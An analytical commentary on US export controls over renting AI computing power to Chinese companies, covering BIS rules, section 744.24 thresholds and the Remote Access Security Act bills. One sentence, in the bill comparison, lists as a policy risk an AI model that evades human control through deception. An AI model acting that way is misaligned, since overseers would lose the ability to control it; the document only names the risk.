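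Four months earlier, BIS had written a red flag for cloud providers themselves in the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Red flag 28 began "You will be providing Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) products or services", as reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The flag applied when the provider would help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights, for a company headquartered outside a short list of favored countries.

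In May 2025 BIS was concerned with what the finished model would do, whereas in January it was concerned that the customer would take the weights abroad without a license, which would make the provider an accomplice to an illegal export. Red flag 28 applied even without any hint of military use. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one, but it was not told to refuse the work. BIS evidently assumed that the rental itself was lawful.

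Red flag 28 no longer has any effect. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster note that the formal repeal in November 2026 also removed ECCN 4E091, so red flag 28 can no longer apply to any model. Its reasoning about accomplices still holds wherever a customer needs a license to take its model weights to its home country. The most common case is probably a customer on the Entity List.

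### Renting to a company on the Entity List

Renting servers in Virginia to a company on the Entity List does not by itself violate the listing. BIS explained in 2021 that a listing requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers in which the listed company takes part. If the rental is none of these, the listing does not restrict it, though the company may still need a license to download the weights of a model it trained on the servers.

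The answer is less certain when the chips are abroad. A listed company that rents chips in Malaysia may count as their new end user, which would make the rental an in-country transfer. But BIS has also used license conditions to limit remote access by such companies. Under a policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the recipient of certain chips in China must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, for instance by parties barred under part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List. BIS would have had less need for this condition if it thought the list already forbade renting to listed companies.

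A listing can also matter in Virginia as evidence of what a provider knows. BIS lists a company when it has reasonable cause to think that the company is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. If the published reason is work for military intelligence, a provider that checks the list can hardly claim not to know about that work. The provider would then need a license under section 744.6 to support it, even though the Entity List itself does not require one for the rental.

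### "Is informed" letters

Under section 744.6, BIS can inform a US person that an activity needs a license because it "could involve" support for a covered purpose, even if that person does not know of any such support. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give one to an individual company or direct that it be given, and BIS must follow a spoken notice with a written one within two working days. BIS could, for example, tell a US cloud provider that it needs a license to keep renting to a particular customer. The provider could then no longer rely on not knowing what the customer was doing. Providers that receive no letter must still comply with the rest of the section.

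BIS can also inform everyone at once by publishing a notice or amending the EAR. In October 2022, it told US persons this way that they needed a license for certain work on advanced chip production in China, including servicing foreign-made equipment, because the work could support weapons of mass destruction. An American technician who knows that a Chinese factory makes advanced chips needs a license to service its machines, even without knowing of any weapon, unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for individuals working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

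Supporters of BIS action on cloud services without new legislation could cite this as a model. BIS could publish a notice that training large AI models for Chinese companies "could involve" support for weapons or military intelligence, and require a license for all such training. The May 2025 policy statement already contains something close to the necessary finding. As of August 2026, section 744.6 had no such notice for cloud services.

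The comparison has weaknesses. The chip factory notice concerns shipments and the servicing of particular equipment, while a cloud notice would cover a service with no connection to a shipment. ECRA also ties the power to a list of specific purposes, and BIS would find it harder to justify a notice on those grounds the more ordinary commercial work it covered. BIS has acknowledged that some AI training poses less of a threat. Its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

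### Two customers in Virginia

Suppose two Chinese companies each rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia for a month. Neither is on the Entity List, and BIS has not sent the provider a letter about either. The contracts are identical except for the companies' names.

The first customer is an online retailer in Hangzhou that wants to train a model to recommend products. The provider is a US person performing a service, so section 744.6 could apply. But recommending products is not a covered purpose, and the provider has no reason to think that the retailer plans any other use that is. The training is for a company headquartered in China, which matches the third item in the May 2025 statement, but the condition about the model's use is not met. The provider therefore does not need a license. If its engineers later learned that the retailer was using the servers to analyze radar images for the navy's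 intelligence staff, the provider would need a license from then on, even if the contract had not changed.

The second customer is a software company in Chengdu whose website advertises its work for the intelligence branch of the Chinese armed forces. It wants to train a model that identifies ships in satellite photographs. Section 744.6 covers services that may benefit a military intelligence service, even if the customer isn't one itself, and the provider has good reason to know that this work will. The provider needs a license even if no chip, program or technical document leaves Virginia, and BIS will presumably refuse it.

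The case is harder if the same Chengdu company rents the same servers to forecast stock levels for a supermarket chain. Under the May 2025 statement, the provider would not need a license, because the forecasting model would not be used for military intelligence. Under the broader wording of section 744.6, the provider would have to consider whether work that helps the company also helps its military client. A cautious provider would probably turn the job down or ask BIS.

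### What a provider can find out

These examples are easy because they specify what the provider knows. Critics can fairly object that a real provider usually knows much less. A customer doing military work can describe it as a shopping project, or rent through a reseller that gives the provider a different name. If they are right, section 744.6 mainly stops customers who carelessly reveal their military work.

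Supporters of the existing rules can reply that a provider can investigate a customer without seeing inside the training run. It can look up the customer's owners, website and government contracts, check the restricted-party lists, and ask for a written statement of what the model is for. If the answers are evasive, a provider that goes ahead risks being found to have known. When BIS has intelligence that the provider lacks, it can inform the provider by letter. This is a good reply for large customers, because a provider that commits thousands of chips to one company for months has the time and the commercial reason to find out who it is. It is weaker for small accounts and resellers.

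One suspected case shows how much can depend on what a company knew about its users. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US AI chips. Suspicion is not a finding that it broke the law. The case would also settle little for the provider in Virginia, because BIS would more naturally pursue a Singapore company over the chips it received than over its services. In its May 2025 statement, BIS cited no enforcement case against a cloud provider.

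Better screening cannot detect uses of a general-purpose model that are decided after training. A company can train a language model for its customer service business and license it to an intelligence agency a year later. During training, the provider has no military use to discover, and even the customer may not have one in mind. End-use controls work best when a product's purpose is settled before the sale, as it is for most missile parts. For overseas data centers, BIS turned in November 2026 to two facts that providers can check more easily: where the customer or its parent is headquartered, and whether the customer's access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

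## The November 2026 rule that controls cloud access through the chips

Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. BIS introduced this requirement in its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule does not declare that renting out computing power is an export, and the rental itself still needs no license. The license is for shipping the chips or putting them to a new use, and BIS considers the data center's customers when deciding whether to grant it. This avoids the old argument about services, because a chip is clearly an item and shipping one abroad is clearly an export.

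The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" because exporters already needed a license to send the same chips to Chinese companies anywhere. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this five-country requirement as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

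### The steps that led to the rule

BIS began to tie chip licenses to the buyer's headquarters in November 2023. Exporters then needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company even in a country where other buyers needed none. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider located in such a country. The requirement covers a Chinese company that runs its own data center in Malaysia, but it does not obviously cover a Malaysian company that owns the chips and rents them to Chinese customers.

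In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added conditions about remote customers when it moved some exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter that wants this review has to satisfy BIS on several points about who will use the chips over a network:

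- No military or military-intelligence user, and no company on the Entity List, will get remote access.
- The recipient has procedures for screening its customers, and the exporter has sent BIS a description of them.
- BIS has a list of the intended IaaS customers that are located in China, Macau or six other countries, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them to users that the license did not disclose, or without BIS's authorization. It also will not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

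If a company trains a model in Shanghai, the weights may never pass through the United States, and BIS would usually have no authority over them. The condition on weights gives BIS some influence over such models by requiring a commitment about the weights in return for approving the chips.

But such conditions bind only companies that need a license. Before November 2026, exporters generally did not need one to send H200s to a Malaysian-owned data center, so BIS had no license to attach conditions to.

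The next step concerned Chinese buyers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR, as part of its worldwide license requirement. After BIS abandoned that scheme in May 2025, exporters wondered whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. A seller therefore needed a license to ship the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* adds that the requirement also covered the less powerful chips in paragraph .b, which the AI Diffusion Rule had left in their original section.

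BIS also wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Baker McKenzie sees "some comfort" for operators but puts a question mark after "Safe Harbor" in its heading. That caution seems right, because BIS limited the assurance to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR and could withdraw it at any time.

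The guidance did not mention remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. BIS issued the rule in November.

### Chips, customers and knowledge

According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers the advanced chips in ECCN 3A090, except for high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in 4A090. It also covers the related ".z" entries and associated software and technology. The section applies to shipments to any country, including close allies that can otherwise receive these chips without a license.

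The exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the items will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to a covered customer. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough. Covered customers are companies headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Shanghai company therefore cannot avoid the control by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. Renting through a reseller does not avoid it either, because BIS also counts indirect access and computing power provided "for" a covered customer.

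The purpose of the work matters much less under section 744.24 than it did under the May 2025 policy statement, which depended on a weapons or military-intelligence use. Headquarters location and the amount of computing power are normally enough to trigger the license requirement. BIS wants to restrict computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese company that rents chips only to answer its users' questions can also need a license.

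BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, although ownership alone does not meet the test. If Chinese investors own 30 percent of an AI company that has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, the exporter should find this out, but the company is not Chinese under section 744.24 unless its real headquarters is in China. A founder who moves a company's management from Beijing to Singapore might therefore take it outside the rule, though BIS could dispute whether the headquarters had really moved.

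The usual allowance for small amounts of US content, called the *de minimis* level, does not apply. Morrison Foerster describes section 744.24 as a "see-through" provision, because it applies to covered US-origin items even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product. A server maker in Taiwan that uses such items is still subject to the license requirement, even if most of the server is foreign. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

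BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but under its January 2026 policy it presumptively denied licenses to ship chips to a Chinese company's own data center outside China. If that policy still applies, the Shanghai company has a better chance of being allowed to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator than of being allowed to install its own in the same building. BIS may see less risk in the rental because the operator keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off, but it can still deny the application.

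### Converting the threshold into chips

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. The total is the sum of the individual chips' TPP, according to the instructions for license applications in the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile, a private website. The table shows this calculation for the H100 and Nvidia's newer B200. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,125 trillion multiply-accumulates.

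| Chip | TPP of one chip | 12,000,000 divided by that TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824 | 758.3 | 759 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 | 42 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic rate, so the threshold also corresponds to 759 H200s. As chips get faster, the threshold will correspond to fewer of them unless BIS raises it.

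TPP is a rate, so the threshold concerns how much computing power a customer can use at once. A customer with 750 H100s stays below it, with 11,868,000 TPP, however long the contract lasts. If those chips run at 40 percent of their peak rate for 90 days, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations:

750 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

That is enough to train a capable language model, though only about 2.3 percent of the 10²⁶-operation threshold BIS set for model weights in January 2025. The rule therefore allows smaller Chinese customers to do serious work while restricting the very large clusters that leading developers use.

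BIS counts "linked data centers" together to keep customers from staying under the threshold by spreading their work over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator connects a site in Malaysia to one in Thailand in this way and gives the Shanghai company 500 H100s at each, the total is 15,824,000 TPP and the rule applies. Two sites do not seem to meet this description merely because they belong to the same operator. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

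How to count several customers at one site is less clear. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s. Each has 6,329,600 TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 12,659,200. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule, which suggests adding them together, but to "an entity" in its description of the new section, which suggests counting them separately. A cautious operator would add them. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

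### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 H100s from a Texas company and plans to rent them to the Shanghai company. The chips total 15,824,000 TPP. If the Texas company knows about the plan, it needs a license under section 744.24 before shipping. It would also need a license because Malaysia is one of the five countries, unless the operator has a US headquarters or parent and the reporting conditions are met. That exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company that equips its own Malaysian data center for the Shanghai company is still subject to section 744.24.

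If the chips are already in Malaysia, BIS relies on its control over in-country transfers. Suppose the operator bought the 1,000 H100s to forecast weather and now wants to rent them to the Shanghai company. The change in end use makes this an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in their racks and the operator still owns them. BIS says the owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder that had no part in the original sale. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for an innocent customer and replace that customer a month later.

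BIS has more difficulty with rentals that began before the rule. If the Shanghai company was already using the 1,000 H100s on November 18, 2026, nobody has to ship a chip or change its use for the rental to continue. BIS gave such data centers 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A pending application is not enough. Data centers that continue without a license "face future export restrictions".

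That warning is weaker in form than an ordinary prohibition, perhaps because BIS would struggle to identify the export, reexport or transfer in an ongoing service. It could still badly hurt a data center, because an operator that cannot buy replacement or next-generation chips will eventually lose its customers, even if BIS never proves that it broke the law. Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect got a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

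The operator would not need a license under section 744.24 to rent the same chips to the Hangzhou retailer for product recommendations. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. It states the exemption right after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that existing recommender services do not need a license either.

But the exemption makes the rule harder to apply. A data center operator can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it rents, but may not be able to see whether those chips are ranking videos or training a chatbot. If a customer claims the exemption, the operator must again investigate what the customer does with the chips. If the operator learns that the retailer has switched its 1,000 H100s from recommendations to training a general-purpose language model, it would presumably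 need a license for the new use.

### Why the rule does not reach Virginia

The new control requires a license only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips in-country. BIS describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located", and that phrase describes where the chips will be used. Read alone, it could include a data center in Virginia.

None of these happens when the Shanghai company rents H100s in Virginia. None happens earlier either, when a Taiwanese factory delivers the chips, because sending them into the United States is neither an export nor a reexport. The provider therefore needs no license under section 744.24, however many chips are involved.

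The rest of BIS's description supports this reading. BIS says that the rule concerns "overseas data centers" and computing power in "foreign data centers", and it referred to "third countries" when it announced the rule. "Wherever located" still has a purpose on this reading, because it extends the control to data centers in countries such as Germany or Japan, not only those in countries with a known diversion problem.

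*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, also found that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States. The group estimated that these data centers supplied about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Renting chips in them remains subject to the US-person controls on weapons and military-intelligence work.

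A US data center could still affect whether a provider needs a license if it is linked to one abroad. Suppose an American provider gives the Shanghai company 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Malaysia and runs the two sites as a single system. Neither site alone exceeds the threshold. If the Virginia chips count toward the total, the provider would need a license to ship the chips for the Malaysian site, even though it needs none for those in Virginia. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers does not exclude American ones, so a provider like this would be wise to ask BIS.

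The rule also gives an American provider a reason to move large Chinese customers to the United States. It could close the Shanghai company's account in Malaysia and open one in Virginia with the same number of chips, and section 744.24 would no longer apply. Not every customer would accept the move. Rogelberg cites a May 2026 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, which suggested that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. That may also give the US government a reason to tolerate rentals at home. BIS could not cover rentals in the United States simply by deleting "overseas" from its explanation, because the control depends on a chip crossing a border or its use changing abroad. BIS would have to rely on another power or get a new one from Congress, such as the one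 in the proposed Remote Access Security Act.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether overseas data centers that served Chinese companies before November 2026 complied with the law. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions that export controls did not bar the Chinese companies' access, and Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's account contestable.

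The 2023 headquarters test required a license to send chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and much may depend on the word "for". If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s solely to fill a contract with the Shanghai company, BIS could argue that the chips were for that company from the start. The operator could reply that it bought the chips for itself, kept them, and sold the Shanghai company a service. BIS's own example at the time was a Chinese company that provided cloud services, not one that bought them.

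The operator's reading also fits the new rule better. If the headquarters test already covered remote customers, it covered them at any number of chips, and BIS would have reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial. Section 744.24 would have loosened the law by allowing access up to 12,000,000 TPP and providing for case-by-case review above that. Yet BIS says that it is "establishing new restrictions" on data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely. BIS could answer that the headquarters test covered only chips bought for a particular Chinese customer, while the new section also covers general-purpose data centers. But BIS would then have a claim against only some earlier rentals, and not most of them.

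This argument matters a lot to operators because the EAR forbid using, storing or servicing an item with knowledge that someone exported it illegally. If a sale in 2024 was unlawful, running the same chips in 2027 could be risky. The assurance of May 31, 2026, offers some protection, but BIS gave it in a document about chips for Chinese-headquartered companies and reserved the right to end it. An operator that now applies for a license may also have to describe its earlier rentals to BIS, which doubts they were legal.

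### Who wrote the rule, and how people reacted

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, directed and wrote the rule. Treasury ordinarily runs sanctions rather than chip controls. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's statement may show that the White House wanted a stricter policy than BIS did, or BIS may have wanted others to answer for the details. Either way, BIS issued the rule under its own name as an amendment to the EAR, and exporters have to follow it like any other.

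Cloud companies and chip makers have their most immediate chance to change the rule during the comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027. BIS can revise the rule after reading the comments. Morrison Foerster wrote that industry had expected some of the rule's changes but not others, and advised companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, according to Rogelberg. That remark is awkward for cloud companies because it supports critics who want to treat renting chips like shipping them. Huang also called remote access "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. This supports the view that earlier rentals were lawful, though Nvidia has an interest in that view because it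 sold many of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the same committee on December 17.

Analysts doubted that the rule would end China's access to American chips. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that smuggling through Southeast Asia would get harder but that the networks would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Section 744.24 applies in those places too, but a smuggler who hides the real customer will not apply for a license. The research firm SemiAnalysis, writing about two weeks after the rule took effect, still expected Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029.

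The rule also puts pressure on countries that host data centers. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, require licenses for more chip exports or lower their standing in the export control system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police its data centers even where its own law allows them to rent to Chinese companies.

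## The case for and against a new statute on remote access

Two bills in Congress, both called the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), would let BIS require a license for renting out computing power even when no chip moves. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025. Neither bill was law as of December 8, 2026, but negotiators had by then added language on remote access to the annual defense bill.

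Both versions would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. To use that power, as Latham & Watkins points out, BIS would have to write regulations on which items need a license and how it will review applications. Because BIS could write strict rules or none, neither version would by itself stop the Shanghai company from renting H100s in Virginia.

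### The argument that Congress must act

Supporters of the bills disagree slightly about how little power BIS has now. McCormick says BIS has no authority to require a license for remote access, and the advocacy group FDD Action repeats this in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In a February letter to Senate leaders, four policy advocates, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), say more cautiously that ECRA "does not explicitly authorize" BIS to regulate remote access. BIS might still have implied authority, in which case a new statute would clarify that authority rather than create it. Courts may eventually have to decide what the bills imply about BIS's existing authority.

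On policy, supporters mostly agree with Representative Bill Huizenga, who told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The February letter cites a *Barron's* report that Tencent, a Chinese technology company barred from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a cloud provider in Japan. According to the letter, this broke no rule because Tencent did not own the chips. If they were B200s, they had a combined TPP of 540,000,000, 45 times the threshold BIS set in November 2026.

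The letter also argues that China rapidly adapts commercial AI developed on American chips for military use. It cites a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties, so a cloud provider that screens only for obvious defense contractors would miss many of them. However, the study looked only at companies that already supplied the military, so it does not show how many Chinese AI companies do.

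The signers call the bill modest and write that it imposes no new controls. That is literally true, but they want it passed so that BIS can impose them, and a cloud company has good reason to judge the bill by the controls BIS could impose under it.

### The two texts compared

The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is the version the House passed, and the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is the version McCormick and Wyden introduced.

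| Clause | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access counts | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; entities located or headquartered there, or whose ultimate parent is; persons subject to those governments' jurisdiction |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Which items | All items subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA, including EAR99 items | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
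| Which services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS only |
| Risk finding by the Secretary of Commerce | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through the use of software |
| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access | Not specified |
| Penalties | Extends ECRA's penalties to remote access, without lowering the standard for criminal guilt | Extends ECRA's penalties to remote access |
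| End date | None | 10 years after enactment |

The House text is broader in almost every respect, and it was broader still when Representative Mike Lawler introduced it in April 2025. As introduced, the *Remote Access Security Act* required no finding of risk and let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House added the finding and removed the catch-all clause. It did not restore a limit from an earlier bill, which covered only items on the Commerce Control List. The House passed that earlier bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

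Some members may have thought they were voting for a narrower bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is the Senate's definition, whereas the text before the House also counted people from countries such as Canada and Germany as foreign persons.

The Senate text covers some customers that the House text may not. The Shanghai company's Delaware subsidiary is a US person, so it is not a "foreign person" under the House text, and BIS would have to argue that the parent was getting access through the subsidiary. The Senate text avoids this problem because its coverage depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. But it covers only access from outside the United States, so the subsidiary's engineers could train the model in Virginia from a California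 office and then send the weights to Shanghai, usually without a license.

The phrase "could pose" lets the Secretary act on a predicted risk. "Has demonstrated" seems to require evidence that the harm or danger has already appeared, which would be hard to provide for a new chip that nobody has yet misused. The Senate text's examples of risks include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automates hacking, or evades human control through deception. The other examples are access to offensive hacking tools and surveillance meant to undermine human rights. The list begins with "such as", so the Secretary could rely on other risks.

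It is unclear whether the Secretary must make this finding about a type of item or about each kind of use. If a finding about H100s in general is enough, BIS could require a license for every covered customer who rents them, including the Hangzhou retailer that trains a recommendation model. If the finding must be about a particular kind of use, providers would again need to know what the customer is training, a requirement that is the main weakness of the existing US-person controls.

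Under ECRA, a person who willfully violates the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can impose civil fines for lesser violations. Both bills would extend these penalties to remote access and let BIS bar violators from using or providing it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) interprets the House bill's reference to negligence as requiring at least a negligent level of knowledge that someone is accessing the item remotely. That requirement may protect some providers, because BIS can usually fine an exporter even for an honest mistake. But the wording is clumsy because it describes the state of mind behind the access, which most naturally means the customer's, while BIS would more often want to penalize the provider.

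The Senate text mainly regulates the "provision" of remote access, so the provider would normally seek the license. The House text regulates the access itself, which makes it easier for BIS to require the customer to seek one. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* concludes that BIS could pursue both American and foreign parties for breaking its restrictions under the House bill.

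### Servers, platforms and finished software

The Senate text takes its definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also recognizes platform as a service (PaaS), which falls between IaaS and software as a service (SaaS). In PaaS, the provider runs the operating system and tools, and the customer supplies its own application or training job.

The table applies the two texts to a few cases. "Yes" means that BIS could write a rule requiring a license once the Secretary had made the necessary finding, not that it would do so.

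| Case | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai company, working from China, rents H100 servers in Virginia | Yes | Yes |
| The same company submits its training job to a managed AI platform in Virginia | Yes | Probably not, because this is PaaS |
| A Chinese chip designer uses controlled design software through a web browser | Yes | No, because this is SaaS |
| A user in Shanghai sends questions to an American AI model through a chat page or programming interface | Probably | No, because this is SaaS |
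| A Canadian accountant uses ordinary bookkeeping software on a US server | In principle, though a finding of serious risk is hard to imagine | No |

The House text probably covers remote use of an AI model, but this is uncertain because the user must have access to an "item". BIS could argue that the item is the model, if weights count as technology or software, or that it is the chip running the model, since each question makes the chip do some work for the user. A company that sells access to its model would reply that the user gets an answer and has no access to either one. The House text doesn't define "access" in a way that would settle this.

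The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate definition in the second row is too narrow, because a company can train a model on a managed platform as easily as on rented servers. If BIS could control only IaaS, a provider could keep a Chinese customer by moving it to a platform that ran on the same chips. IAPS would add PaaS to the definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would keep the limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

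IAPS's amendment would close an obvious gap and add little burden, since a provider that runs the platform usually knows more about the job than one that rents out bare servers. But the word "operate" in the amendment might be read to include sending questions to a hosted model, in which case the amendment could cover many ordinary uses of AI models that IAPS classes as SaaS.

IAPS also warns of the opposite problem, that too broad a bill would give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The House text could do this, because most business software used over the internet is subject to the EAR and almost everyone outside the United States is a foreign person. Supporters can answer that ECRA is already this broad for physical goods, and that BIS leaves most of them alone. But software companies have built their businesses on the assumption that a subscription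 is not an export, and under the House text they would depend on BIS choosing not to restrict their services.

### Access to AI models

The drafting problem has had practical consequences in BIS's treatment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. IAPS reports that the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on the controls on military intelligence and defined the restricted conduct in terms of sending or taking the models out of the country.

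A customer who uses a model over the internet does not receive a copy of it, so under the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion nobody exports the software. Anthropic nevertheless shut off access to the models themselves. IAPS infers that the company took the letter to cover remote use, and it doubts that current law clearly allows BIS to restrict such use. A company that receives such a letter has strong reasons to comply even if its lawyers disagree, so Anthropic's response is weak evidence that BIS had the authority.

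A statute that included SaaS would give BIS clear authority to control access to AI models. IAPS does not treat that as a reason to leave SaaS out, and suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS can and cannot do, so that the government relies less on powers that do not fit AI models well. This is a reasonable argument for detailed limits, but the House text has almost none. It would give BIS the authority without specifying, for example, whether BIS could restrict a model's users in allied countries.

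### The case against a new statute

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 by 51 to 0. Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, though 22 members later voted no. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the Democrats' half of the debating time, supported it and criticized President Trump for doing too little. Objections have come more from lawyers who advise cloud companies than from declared opponents, and the Senate bill lists several of these objections as subjects for study.

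*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt compliance at cloud companies. For nearly twenty years, these companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A cloud company may open thousands of accounts in a day, often without speaking to anyone, whereas a chip seller makes a limited number of large sales and can check each buyer. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies consider screening users by location and internet address, controlling logins more strictly and keeping records of who uses which resources. Large providers probably do much of this already for security reasons, so smaller ones would feel the cost more.

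These records also raise a privacy problem, which gets worse if BIS bases its rules on what customers do. To tell a weapons model from a shopping model, a provider might have to look at data that it now promises not to inspect. S. 3519 would require Commerce to hold a public roundtable with industry and to report publicly within a year on how to maximize privacy and minimize compliance costs for companies seeking licenses. The sponsors evidently took these concerns seriously, but a report written after the controls exist is weaker protection than a limit in the statute.

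Customers with no connection to China might also leave American cloud providers. Latham & Watkins advises cloud users to plan for temporarily losing access while a license application is pending. Under the House text, a hospital in Munich could respond to that advice by choosing a European provider. It would have less reason to worry under the Senate text, because Congress would have to amend that text before BIS could use it against an ordinary German customer. S. 3519 would also require Commerce to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the American cloud industry's competitiveness.

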